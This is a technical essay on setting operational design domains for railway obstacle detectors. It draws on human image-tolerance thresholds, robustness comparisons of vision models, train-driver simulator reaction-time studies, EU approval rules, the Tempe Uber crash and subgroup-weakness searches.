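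To find the limit of human tolerance, the researchers sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. The threshold is where a statistical test first indicates that people do worse than on the originals. Each transformation has two thresholds. People's accuracy holds up to t_c, and they keep giving the same answers as for the original, right or wrong, up to t_p.

| Transformation | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
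|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB colour change | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

The brightness values are uncertain, because the running text of the paper gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead of 0.87.

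People could still pick out cars at a blur Δv of 0.98, where only 2% of the image information remains as measured by VIF, but they tolerated colour jitter only up to 0.48. Equal values of Δv therefore don't mean equal difficulty, so an engineer cannot use one transformation's threshold for another.

An engineer also cannot apply a threshold to a different kind of picture, as the CIFAR-10 columns show. Thresholds do seem stable within one collection. When Hu and colleagues recalculated the ImageNet curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the full set. A railway would still need its own experiment, using pictures from its own cameras that show people on the track instead of cars. It would also need enough participants, because a small experiment can easily miss a real drop in human performance. The threshold is then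 too high, and the machine must meet a stricter requirement than human eyesight justifies.

### Two requirements that a program can check

Let f be the component, f* the correct labels and m a measure of performance such as accuracy. P_X is the distribution of original pictures, and P_T,t the distribution of pictures that transformation T has altered by no more than Δv = t. Correctness-preservation requires that

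m(f, f*, P_T,t_c) ≥ m(f, f*, P_X)

In words, the component must be at least as accurate on altered pictures within the human-tolerated range as on the originals.

Prediction-preservation concerns whether the component sticks to its answers. Let d be 0 if it gives the same answer for x and x′, and 1 if the answers differ. The similarity s is then 1 − E[d(f(x), f(x′))], which is the expected share of unchanged answers, and the requirement is

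s(f, P_T,t_p) ≥ s(f, P_T,ε)

The right-hand side is the similarity for minimally changed pictures (Δv ≤ ε). Unchanged pictures are not used as the reference because comparing each original with itself would always give 100%, a target that might be unreachable for any component. For the human data, Hu and colleagues set ε so that the least altered 5% of pairs served as the reference.

In a small example from their paper, the two give different results. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels one of three original pictures correctly. After brightness changes, it labels two of six correctly, so its accuracy is still one third and it preserves correctness. But it gives the same label as before for only five of the six, compared with three out of three for the mildest changes, so it fails prediction-preservation.

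A railway could check the second requirement on unlabelled footage. However, a component can pass it by being consistently wrong. Both requirements are also relative, so a detector that finds only 60% of people on a clear day can satisfy correctness-preservation by finding 60% through frost. The maker still has to set an absolute limit on missed detections.

### A blur that people tolerate and ResNet50 does not

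For defocus blur, people's accuracy holds up to Δv = 0.98. On blurred images from ImageNet-C, a standard test set of degraded pictures, ResNet50 gets 99.09% of the car decisions right. Its accuracy is 99.21% within the human-tolerated range and 99.61% on the originals, so it falls short of correctness-preservation by 0.40 percentage points. Blur that does not reduce people's accuracy therefore roughly doubles the model's errors, from 39 to 79 per 10,000 pictures.

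An average also depends on how many hard cases it includes, as with the railway detector's miss rate at dusk. ImageNet-C uses only five preset strengths for each type of image change, which leaves parts of the range that humans tolerate with few or no test images. Hu and colleagues instead draw strengths at random from the whole range. But they still average over that range, so good results on mild blur can offset failures near the threshold.

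To decide whether a model passes, they sample many batches of pictures and compute the mean shortfall Δm̂ and its standard deviation σ. The model passes with 95% confidence if

Δm̂ + 1.645σ ≤ 0

For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, Δm̂ is 0.0045 and σ is 0.0061. Δm̂ + 1.64σ is about 0.0145, so the model fails the requirement. None of the 13 models tested passed any requirement at this confidence level, which the paper attributes to training data that did not cover the range of image conditions humans tolerate.

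The test itself probably contributed. ResNet50 scored 99.53% on the originals in the noise test, so a perfect score on the noisy pictures would bring Δm̂ down only to −0.0047. The spread would also shrink, to about 0.0043 if originals and noisy pictures had contributed equally to it. The sum would then be about 0.0024, so a model with a perfect score on the noisy pictures would still fail. Larger batches would reduce the spread, and an explicit tolerance of, say, half a percentage point would let a model pass without doing better on damaged pictures than on clean ones. As it stands, a failed test leaves open whether the model does as well on altered pictures as on the originals.

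The rankings are more informative than the verdicts. Under JPEG compression, the model RLAT ranked first of seven on the standard benchmark but fifth on correctness-preservation. Another model, RLATAugMixNoJSD, ranked second on both but last on prediction-preservation, so its accuracy did not show how often it changed its answers.

### Whether people still see better

All 13 models came from papers published in 2021 or earlier, so their results are dated. In a larger follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, the same group (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models and 7,718 people on 14 kinds of degradation, with 16 categories instead of two. They plotted performance against Δv for each kind of degradation and gave every level of visual change equal weight. This largely removes the problem of uneven test sets.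 ImageNet-C covered only a third of the range for motion blur, while their own test images covered 97%.

The curves also support a threshold, because human accuracy declined slowly up to a turning point and then fell quickly for every degradation. No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. A few models did better than people in heavy noise, beyond a Δv of about 0.85. The standard ResNet-50 reproduced 64% of the area under the human accuracy curve for median blur, and 83% after the researchers retrained it on suitably degraded pictures.

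Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that blur and noise no longer test how models handle unfamiliar images, because training data from the web already contains plenty of both. They created six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small unrelated pictures, and compared 58 models with 19 students in a laboratory. The best model matched or beat the best student on most of the distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of one that reduces a picture to bent vertical lines. The models and the students also made different mistakes.

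Blur remains a harder case for machines. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared several families of models with an existing set of human answers. The models usually beat people on clean or nearly clean pictures, but often did worse than people under strong low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail much as blur does. Training seems to matter too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a model whose training was modelled on the development of human sight lost accuracy under blur at roughly the human rate, while a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped sharply.

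These studies all use photographs of single objects, so they don't settle how a current detector of people on the track compares with a driver. But they are a reason not to assume that meeting the human threshold is always the harder task. Where a model already recognizes more than people do, the threshold is a minimum, and the maker has no reason to stop there.

Xu and colleagues also offer a way round the trouble with comparing Δv values. They grade each degradation directly by how far it lowers human accuracy:

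Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d and l_u are the mean accuracies on degraded and undegraded pictures after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The term s_u is the standard deviation for the undegraded pictures. Two conditions with the same score are about equally hard for people, whatever caused the difficulty. Only 7 of the 65 conditions produced no statistically significant change in human accuracy. The thresholds of Hu and colleagues are more generous, perhaps partly because telling a car from anything else is easier than choosing among 16 categories. The threshold would probably also differ between "is anything on the track?" and "is it a person?"

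### Why a human threshold is not yet an ODD boundary

The range of image conditions that people tolerate is a target for the component, but the component's ODD can turn out narrower or wider. If the detector fails at a level of blur that people tolerate, the maker can retrain it or exclude that level of blur from the ODD.

The rule does not require a system to handle conditions in which people also fail, but the system's task still may. In an online experiment with 165 participants, *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) found that covering parts of a picture lowered human accuracy from 93% to 85–87%. Occlusion of that kind would lie outside the human-tolerated range, but a railway that wants to protect a worker half hidden behind a mast must still include it.

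Δv is also hard to use in operation because calculating it requires the undamaged original image. A camera on a moving train delivers only the blurred image, so neither the driver nor a monitor can tell whether Δv has passed 0.98. Before the limit can go into an ODD, engineers have to relate it to something they can measure on board, such as the sharpness of a known signal post. Even then, VIF may be the wrong measure, since it estimates quality as people perceive it. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) instead assesses whether an image is good enough for the model that has to use it.

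Each threshold applies to only one kind of change. People and machines may both fail on an image that is within the separate limits for blur and contrast if both changes occur together, as at dusk. Testing pairs of conditions, as in the previous section, would therefore require human data for the pairs too. Shen and colleagues found that people's curves were statistically indistinguishable across five kinds of blur, and likewise across four kinds of noise, so one human experiment can serve each group. The models' performance varied within a group, so engineers still have to test them on each kind of blur and noise.

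A train driver can watch a doubtful shape for several seconds, but the participants had only a fifth of a second. Li and colleagues gave their students 2.5 seconds. Hu and colleagues defend the shorter limit as fair, and Shen and colleagues add that it reduces the influence of recurrent processing, in which the brain passes information back and forth to refine its first impression. That is reasonable for comparing two visual systems. For a railway, however, the useful benchmark is what a driver would have seen in the time available, and a glance probably understates it. The participants were also alert and expecting cars, so railways also need measurements of drivers at work.

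**Detection.** The car experiment asked what was in a picture, while a railway detector must also find where it is. Hu and colleagues responded with a second paper. In *DecompoVision* (2023) they split detection into locating an object (L) and classifying it once located (C):

P(C, L) = P(L) · P(C | L)

People locate and classify objects as separate tasks, each with its own time limit, and the engineer checks the machine against a requirement for each. A detector that meets both also meets the requirement for detection as a whole, but it can meet the overall requirement without meeting both. *DecompoVision* applies the method to 13 detectors. Two had the same average precision for detecting people, 0.39. One scored 0.77 for meeting the location requirement and 0.84 for classification, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second may be the better choice for a train that brakes for any obstacle,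 because locating the obstacle matters more than classifying it.

The reply does not cover missed detections. Its decomposition applies to precision, the share of reports that are correct, and a person the detector never reports does not lower that share. Missed detections therefore need their own requirement. The human evidence is also narrower than in the first study, because the project's page, *Human Experiment*, lists only artificial frost and brightness for the detection tasks.

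Hu and colleagues removed the time-related hazards from their checklist at the start, so their method does not cover a raindrop that crosses the windscreen and hides a person for half a second. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) points out that a disturbance in video can affect the continuity between frames as well as their appearance. Using more frames can help. If a detector missed a person in 20% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss the person in five successive frames only 0.03% of the time. But the misses may not be independent, because a blurred lens stays blurred from one frame to the next and could cause all five.

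Fog is not among the eight transformations, and simply reducing contrast would simulate it poorly. In uniform fog, contrast falls with distance d roughly as e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility. With 150 m of visibility, an object keeps 37% of its contrast at 50 m, 14% at 100 m and 5% at 150 m. Reducing contrast by the same amount across the whole picture fades the rails in front of the train as much as a person in the distance. A better simulation can account for distance, but real fog is also patchy, wets the windscreen and scatters light from the headlamps.

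*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that a detector that copes with artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on blur caused by motion or a badly focused lens, although the images look much alike to people. Synthetic tests can therefore warn of failures, but passing one is only weak evidence that a detector will work in real weather. To set a limit for fog, a railway would do better to record real fog alongside a visibility meter and show the same footage to drivers and the detector.

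Human vision cannot set the range of conditions for a sensor without a human equivalent, such as lidar. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works only for pixel-level changes, not geometric ones. It is even less suited to lidar, which outputs a cloud of measured points. Fog or spray removes some of these points and adds false ones. Engineers could display the cloud on a screen and ask people what they see, but this would measure how well people read an unfamiliar display, and their failure would not justify a failure by the system. At night a lidar can also detect an unlit person whom no driver could see, so a limit based on eyesight would exclude conditions the sensor was fitted to handle. The range of conditions has to come from the task, for instance from the 400 m that the train needs to stop at 80 km/h, and from tests of the sensor in real fog and spray.

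## How do studies of human operators identify the conditions that matter?

A train driver first sees a person on the track as a speck several hundred metres away, and also has signals and instruments to read. To find out what delays detection, human-factors researchers change some conditions, keep the rest as constant as they can, and time the driver's response. They can vary the object's size, its contrast with the background, the speed of approach, the lighting, the scenery and the driver's workload, meaning the other demands on the driver's attention.

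A factor that clearly changes how people perform becomes a candidate for the ODD. Engineers then need a way to measure it on the railway and must check whether it also affects the detector, because something that slows people down may have little effect on a camera. For example, a busy driver may overlook a person on the track, but a neural network runs the same calculation on every image. Workload therefore matters for the ODD only if the driver is still involved in the task.

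### Cubes on a simulated track

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Technical University of Berlin timed 43 professional train drivers in two simulators. *When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) reports the DLR sessions and an online experiment. *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from both simulators. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) describes the public dataset, which contains 711 measurements, 424 from 25 drivers at DLR and 287 from 18 drivers in Berlin. All three publications rest on the same sessions, so their agreement is not a replication.

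At irregular intervals a cube appeared about 800 m ahead, on or beside a straight and nearly level stretch of track, and stayed visible until the train reached it. Drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw it. The cubes had edges of 90 or 180 cm. Some were bright orange, like a safety jacket, and others were a dull orange-brown with about half the contrast. The trains ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h under one of three operating regimes:

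- **PZB**, a German protection system that acts at fixed points along the line while the driver watches lineside signals;
- **ETCS**, the European Train Control System, here with the signals shown on a display in the cab;
- **on-sight driving**, here at no more than 40 km/h and without a protection system.

The researchers left out unrealistic combinations, such as PZB at 160 km/h, which left 35 conditions across the two simulators. Each driver completed every condition in one simulator, so the researchers could compare the same driver across conditions.

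Reaction times cannot fall below zero, but a few are very long. Cogan and colleagues therefore modelled their logarithm:

log(reaction time) = β₀ + β_size + β_contrast + β_speed + β_regime + u + ε

Here u is the individual driver's tendency to be quick or slow, and ε is the remaining variation. Because the scale is logarithmic, each added term multiplies the reaction time by a factor. The baseline is the cube that looked largest, in bright orange, at 100 km/h under PZB. Its coefficient is β₀ = 0.34, which gives a reaction time of e^0.34 ≈ 1.4 seconds. The coefficient for low contrast is 0.22, and e^0.22 ≈ 1.25, so drivers took about 25% longer to react to dull cubes.

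Size mattered far more. Drivers needed about three times as long for the middle sizes as for the largest cube, and more than four times as long for the smallest. "Size" here means the angle the cube fills in the driver's view, because the same cube looked bigger at DLR than in Berlin. A real 180 cm cube at 800 m fills about 7.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The cube shown to drivers filled 7.56 arcminutes in Berlin but 13.43 at DLR, as much as a real cube at about 460 m.

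For the online experiment, Wasle and colleagues showed videos from the DLR simulator to 70 people who were not train drivers and asked them to press a button. Their median reaction times were 4.3 seconds for small cubes and 1.5 seconds for large ones, similar to the drivers' 4.9 and 1.5 seconds in the simulator. The drivers' reaction times also barely correlated with their years of experience. The size effect therefore probably reflects how visible a cube is on a screen more than any skill of train drivers. A railway could use cheap online tests to screen candidate factors before it books a simulator.

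Size and contrast become parameters at both levels of the ODD. For the whole system, the maker can state the smallest object for which the train has to stop, and for the component, this limit is converted to a size in pixels. With the camera from the earlier example, a 90 cm cube at 800 m is 4.5 pixels wide. Contrast becomes the difference between those pixels and their neighbours. German rail now has a common format for recording such parameters, the standard DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which began as a rail ODD taxonomy developed by the research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

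### Faster trains and quicker reactions

Drivers noticed a cube sooner when the train approached it faster. Compared with reaction times at 100 km/h, those in the combined data were 136% longer at 40 km/h and 29% shorter at 160 km/h. Cogan and colleagues suggest that drivers look further ahead at high speed and that the cube grows more quickly in their view.

The typical reaction times at DLR were 7.8, 2.6 and 1.8 seconds at 40, 100 and 160 km/h. The train covers 87, 72 and 78 m in those times, so the drivers sounded the horn about 720 m from the cube at every speed. If drivers always noticed a cube at the same distance, slowing from 100 to 40 km/h would lengthen the reaction time by 150%, close to the measured 136%. Most of the speed effect may therefore arise because a faster train reaches that distance sooner.

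The next table shows the distance left to the cube when the driver sounded the horn, calculated from the geometric mean reaction times that Cogan and colleagues report. The last row gives the braking distance at 0.7 m/s².

| Cube | 40 km/h, PZB | 100 km/h, PZB | 160 km/h, ETCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and bright, DLR | 2.9 s, 768 m left | 1.2 s, 766 m left | 1.1 s, 749 m left |
| Small and dull, DLR | 15.7 s, 625 m left | 4.7 s, 668 m left | 2.3 s, 697 m left |
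| Small and dull, Berlin | 11.1 s, 677 m left | 7.8 s, 584 m left | 4.8 s, 588 m left |
| Braking distance | 88 m | 551 m | 1,411 m |

The longest reaction time, 15.7 seconds, occurred where it does least harm, since the remaining distance was seven times what a train at 40 km/h needs to stop. For the small dull cube in Berlin at 100 km/h, only 33 m remain beyond the braking distance, which leaves 1.2 seconds for the driver to decide that the object is dangerous and for the brakes to take hold. At 160 km/h, the train can't stop within 800 m. Even if the driver reacted in 1.1 seconds, it would reach the cube at about 110 km/h.

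Measuring only reaction time can also miss errors. Cogan and colleagues cite an experiment with a virtual-reality train simulator in which drivers reacted faster at higher speeds but detected objects less accurately. The faster reactions therefore do not show that objects are easier to detect at higher speeds.

### What train protection did and did not change

In the DLR data, Wasle and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in reaction time between ETCS and PZB after allowing for speed. They had expected slower reactions with ETCS because its display draws the driver's eyes into the cab. The raw median was in fact shorter under ETCS, at 1.9 seconds compared with 4.5 seconds under PZB, but the ETCS runs took place at 100 and 160 km/h and the PZB runs at 40 and 100 km/h. In the data from both simulators, reactions under ETCS were 7% shorter, which was also not significant.

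The online volunteers' reactions took about 31% longer on the PZB route, even though they had no cab displays to watch and the protection system should not have affected them. Wasle and colleagues suspect the scenery, because this route had more curves and more varied vegetation and buildings, and it lacked the overhead line masts that framed the other route. Visual clutter beside the track is therefore a plausible ODD parameter, although the researchers did not set out to study it. A proper test would change the scenery and keep the protection system the same.

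Reactions were 47% shorter in on-sight driving than under PZB, but nearly all of the benefit came from one simulator. At DLR, drivers at 40 km/h typically took 1.4 seconds to react to a large cube on sight and 4.3 seconds under PZB. In Berlin, the typical times across all four kinds of cube were 8.9 seconds on sight and 9.2 seconds under PZB. On-sight driving was always the last block of the session, when drivers had had the most practice and might have been most tired. Cogan and colleagues call the effects of both the protection systems and on-sight driving inconclusive.

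### From detection distance to permitted speed

The distance at which someone notices an obstacle determines how fast the train may go. The braking rule from the rail example gives the required detection range R for a speed v, a reaction time t and a deceleration a. Its second term is the average speed while braking, v / 2, multiplied by the v / a seconds that the train needs to stop:

R = v · t + v² / (2a)

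With the same illustrative reaction time of 2 seconds and deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) needs about 607 m to stop: 56 m before it brakes and 551 m while braking. Cutting the reaction time to 1 second would shorten the total by only 28 m. Slowing to 90 km/h would shorten it by about 110 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed from which the train can stop within a given range:

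v = −a · t + √(a² · t² + 2 · a · R)

Tagiew and Balaji collected older measurements of the distances at which drivers notice people and objects on real tracks. The speeds below are calculated from those distances, assuming 2 seconds for the driver to decide and the brakes to respond, and the same deceleration as before, 0.7 m/s².

| What the driver had to notice | Typical distance | Highest speed that allows a stop |
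|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, Germany | 400 m | 80 km/h |
| Adult-sized target, Russia | 323 m | 72 km/h |
| Person without a safety jacket, Germany | 240 m | 61 km/h |
| Child-sized target, Russia | 186 m | 53 km/h |
| Person at night, Germany | under 60 m | under 28 km/h |

In the Russian tests, visibility was more than 10 km, but drivers noticed the adult-sized target at 323 m on average. The visibility in a weather report is therefore only an upper limit for R. In fog with 150 m of visibility, even the earlier limit of 47 km/h is too high if drivers or the detector notice people only at 100 m. On a clear day, the person's size and contrast limit R.

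Typical distances are also too long for setting a speed limit, because drivers will often be closer than that when they notice the person. The shortest distance for the adult-sized target in the Russian tests was 147 m, and using it instead of the typical distance lowers the permitted speed from 72 to 47 km/h.

Lighting has a much larger effect than anything the simulator studies varied. In one set of German field experiments, drivers noticed a 0.4 m² rectangle with 30% contrast from more than 750 m away by day but only 60 m away at night. Neither simulator study compared day with night, so an engineer who took parameters only from their regression results would leave out lighting, which may matter most.

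### The driver as a reference system

These measurements could play a role in approval under European railway law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common method for assessing the risks of changes to the railway. Tagiew and Balaji quote its first annex, which lets an applicant show that a risk is acceptable by following codes of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

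The comparison needs a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, and operational and environmental conditions must be similar to those of the new system. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can serve as the reference for the functions that a detector takes over. The detector does not have to do everything a driver can.

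The requirement for similar interfaces favours ordinary cameras. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye, so its maker can compare the two function by function. A lidar receives different information from the eye, so its maker would have to reach at least the same level of safety by using another reference system, following codes of practice or estimating the risk explicitly.

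The comparison requires similar conditions, so the maker needs human data for each part of the ODD in which it wants to rely on the comparison. Measurements of drivers on straight track in clear daylight cannot justify a detector for curves in fog. Tagiew and Balaji point out that even measurements from Japan or Russia may not carry over to a German line.

DIN (2025) published a guide to such measurements, *Human performance regarding the dynamic driving task for the specification of AI in ATO* (automatic train operation). It compares the eye with a camera in properties such as acuity and colour distinction, and covers performance measures including reaction time, distance to the obstacle and the rate of avoided accidents. But it does not set the values a driverless train must reach for authorisation, so regulators still have no official number against which to judge a detector.

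The rules can also change. Great Britain has had its own legal framework since leaving the EU, and RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* is due for another review towards the end of 2026, after the release of an updated regulation.

Accident records show that human drivers can be a low benchmark for a detector. Tagiew and Balaji cite an estimate that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions. The estimate comes from an analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. A detector that matched this record would still fail to prevent most collisions. The railway's safety presumably depends much more on fences, level crossings and other measures that keep people and vehicles off the track. A new driverless line without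 those measures would not be as safe, even if its detector matched a human driver.

### How far the simulator can stand in for the cab

A simulator has relative validity if it shows which conditions make a task harder, and absolute validity if its measured values also hold in reality. The German studies have some relative validity, since separate analyses of the two simulators showed similar patterns, but their absolute values are less certain.

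The small bright cube in the Berlin simulator allows a rough comparison with field results. It was the colour of a safety jacket, its face had about the area of a standing adult, and it looked about as large as it would at 800 m in reality. At 100 km/h under PZB, drivers typically noticed it after 5.6 seconds, when they were still 644 m away. In the German field experiments, the typical detection distance for a person in a safety jacket was 400 m. Under the stopping formula, the simulator distance would permit 103 km/h and the field distance 80 km/h. A person in a jacket is harder to see than a solid orange cube, so the difference does not necessarily mean the simulator is wrong, but a speed limit should not be taken directly from its results.

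Expectancy probably explains part of the difference. The drivers knew that orange and brown cubes would appear, and at DLR they encountered 18 in about 80 minutes of driving. On a real line, a driver may go months without encountering a person on the track. The cubes also appeared suddenly at a fixed distance, and sudden changes tend to attract attention. In reality, the driver often has to notice something that has been visible all along as a tiny dot.

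Each driving block in the simulators lasted at most 35 minutes. The drivers rated themselves as alert or fairly alert throughout, so these data provide little evidence about the seventh hour of a shift. Cogan and colleagues also note that drivers did not have to judge whether a cube was dangerous, talk to a dispatcher or check a timetable, and that missing a cube would harm no one.

Some differences could make drivers perform better on a real line than in the simulator. Drivers on a familiar line know where people tend to cross and can watch those places closely, whereas the simulated routes were new to them. Real danger may also make them search harder. But most of the simplifications made the simulator task easier, so its results are closer to what an attentive driver can do than to what drivers do on an ordinary day.

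Cogan and colleagues leave it to future work to turn the reaction times into a safe detection range or a minimum obstacle size. None of the three publications writes an ODD from the results and then tests it on recordings from trains in service, so the factors remain candidates. Such a test would have to record the light, contrast and scenery at each real encounter, and the distance at which the driver reacted.

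### Average or attentive drivers

Reaction times vary widely even in the same conditions. In the model by Cogan and colleagues, the combined standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is about 0.81. If the logarithms of the reaction times are normally distributed, one reaction in twenty takes more than e^(1.645 × 0.81) ≈ 3.8 times as long as the median. Tagiew and Balaji could not rule out that the data depart from this distribution, so the factor of 3.8 is a rough estimate.

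At 100 km/h, a typical reaction to the small dull cube at DLR takes 4.7 seconds, and a slow one takes about 18. The train covers 500 m in 18 seconds, which leaves 300 m, far too little to stop. About 78% of the variation not explained by the tested conditions is within individual drivers, so the same person can react quickly to one cube and slowly to the next. "The attentive driver" therefore describes a state any driver can be in, and choosing better drivers would remove only part of the variation in reaction times.

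When the driver is the fallback, the railway should be cautious by planning for slow reactions and setting a lower speed. But using those slow reactions as the benchmark for a machine weakens the requirement, because a detector could pass by noticing the cube at 300 m when an ordinary alert driver notices it at 668 m.

There is a reasonable case for using the average driver as the benchmark. The regulation compares a new system with one already proven in use, and today's drivers are sometimes tired or distracted. If a detector would cause fewer deaths than they do, rejecting it because an attentive driver could do better would lead to more deaths.

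However, a yearly average can hide poor detection at dusk, as the earlier miss rates showed. A separate benchmark for each condition, based on attentive operators, prevents this. It is also the kind of benchmark that simulators can measure best.

The public dataset cannot yet supply a complete benchmark because, as Tagiew and Balaji point out, its cleaned data do not show how many cubes drivers missed. The 25 drivers at DLR were each shown 18 cubes and the 18 in Berlin were each shown 17, which should have produced 756 reactions. The dataset has 711, so about 6% are missing. Some are missing because of technical faults and data cleaning, and others may be missing because drivers did not notice the cubes. Average reaction times leave out missed detections, even though missing a person matters more than reacting slowly.

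For the regional train, the maker could use the stopping distance as the requirement wherever the train can stop in time and treat the attentive driver's performance in the same conditions as a minimum. At 160 km/h, the train cannot stop within 800 m, so the maker would instead compare the system with the driver on how early the horn sounds and how much speed the train loses before the impact.

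## How can engineers find the conditions in which the model itself fails?

Expert lists, image tests with volunteers and simulator studies with drivers all identify conditions that people can name. The railway detector may also fail for reasons that none of these methods identify. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that developers who rely too heavily on a domain described in human terms will gain false confidence and miss safety problems.

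Ryan and McDermid compare neural networks with ordinary equipment. An engineer can specify a temperature range for a pump, build the pump for that range and fit a thermometer that shows when conditions leave it. The people who run the pump also have much the same idea of "too hot" as its designers. Neither is true of a neural network, which receives arrays of numbers and has no concept of the surroundings they came from. Fog and rain are hard for people but may not be equally hard for the network, which can also fail where people have no trouble. In their example, the widely used detector YOLOv5 labelled a picture of street art as a bus, a mistake that a limit on fog or rain would not prevent.

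The conditions in which a model performs well enough can be called its actual domain. If the declared domain is wider, the railway will rely on the detector in conditions where it doesn't work well enough, and if it is narrower, the railway will give up operation that would have been safe.

Ryan and McDermid propose that developers design and train the model using the human description, then test and analyse it to find out where it works, and use the results to refine the domain. Safety engineers decide what to do about each gap. Retraining is justified only if the gap is dangerous enough and no other measure deals with it better. For example, if the detector misses people in front of one graffiti-covered wall, the railway could limit trains there to 20 km/h, so that they need only about 33 m to stop.

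This short position paper reports no experiment, and its authors are unsure how feasible the approach is. The blur tests described earlier give its premise some support, since blur that did not reduce people's accuracy roughly doubled ResNet50's errors.

### The Tempe collision

Ryan and McDermid cite a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the crash happened at night, but the road was dry and lit by street lamps.

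The system in Uber's self-driving car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 m away. Braking at 7 m/s² from 45 mph, the car would have stopped in about 29 m. But the NTSB records that the system classified her first as a vehicle, later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the neighbouring lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that it discarded her earlier path with each new label. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

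A written domain that included pedestrians and lit roads at night would have covered this scene. But the case only partly supports Ryan and McDermid, because one of the gaps was in the design, and a careful reviewer could have found it on paper. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019). It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

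Railway engineers should test detectors on image sequences as well as single images, because a detector that classifies an object as a person, then a signal post, then a person again may pass a detection-range test even though its output is too unstable for the braking system to act on.

### Searching for weak subgroups

The simplest way to find the conditions in which a model fails is to sort the test images by condition and calculate the miss rate for each. The difficulty is getting enough images for each condition. If the detector misses 10 of 50 people at dusk, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

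A second difficulty is that combining properties creates many subgroups to test. Nine yes-or-no properties, such as "dark clothing" or "blurred", define 18 single-property subgroups and 144 subgroups that combine two, 162 in all. If an engineer tests each at the usual 5% significance level, about eight will look weak by chance even if the detector has no weakness. Any subgroup that looks weak therefore needs a second test on new images.

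Most image collections don't record such properties at all. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, fill them in automatically. They cut each person out of the image and use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to label age, clothing colour, blur and similar properties. A search program called SliceLine then scores every subgroup S of the dataset D:

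score(S) = α · (e_S − e_D) / e_D − (1 − α) · (|D| − |S|) / |S|

Here e_S and e_D are the error rates in the subgroup and the whole dataset, |S| and |D| are their sample counts, and α is 0.95. The first term rises with the error rate, and the second penalises small subgroups.

The penalty matters for safety because it can push small subgroups with high error rates down the list. If the average error rate is 5%, a subgroup with 30% of the people and an error rate of 10% scores 0.83, while one with 2% of the people and an error rate of 20% scores 0.40. If the second subgroup held only 1% of the people, its score would fall to −2.1. Crouching track workers could easily be such a subgroup, and an engineer who reads only the top of the list would miss them. Rare but dangerous conditions therefore need a separate check.

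CLIP also makes mistakes, which dilute a real weakness by mixing in people who don't belong to the subgroup. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with an approximation:

e_S ≈ [e_C · q_N − e_N · (1 − q_C)] / (q_C + q_N − 1)

Here e_C and e_N are the error rates among people with and without the label, and q_C and q_N are the shares of those groups that CLIP sorted correctly. On RailSem19, a public collection of railway images, hand checks of 60 samples per label suggested that CLIP had correctly sorted 65% of the people labelled "construction worker" and 97% of the rest. If a detector failed on 30% of the people labelled as workers and 10% of the rest, the corrected error rate for workers would be (0.30 × 0.97 − 0.10 × 0.35) / 0.62 ≈ 41%.

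The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but the paper's experiments indicate that this is not always true. For example, both can fail on a blurred figure. The correction still helped in a test on portraits whose true properties were known, where an image classifier had to recognise each portrait as a person. For women wearing hats, the error rate estimated from the labels was 38% without the correction and 61% with it, compared with a true rate of 69%.

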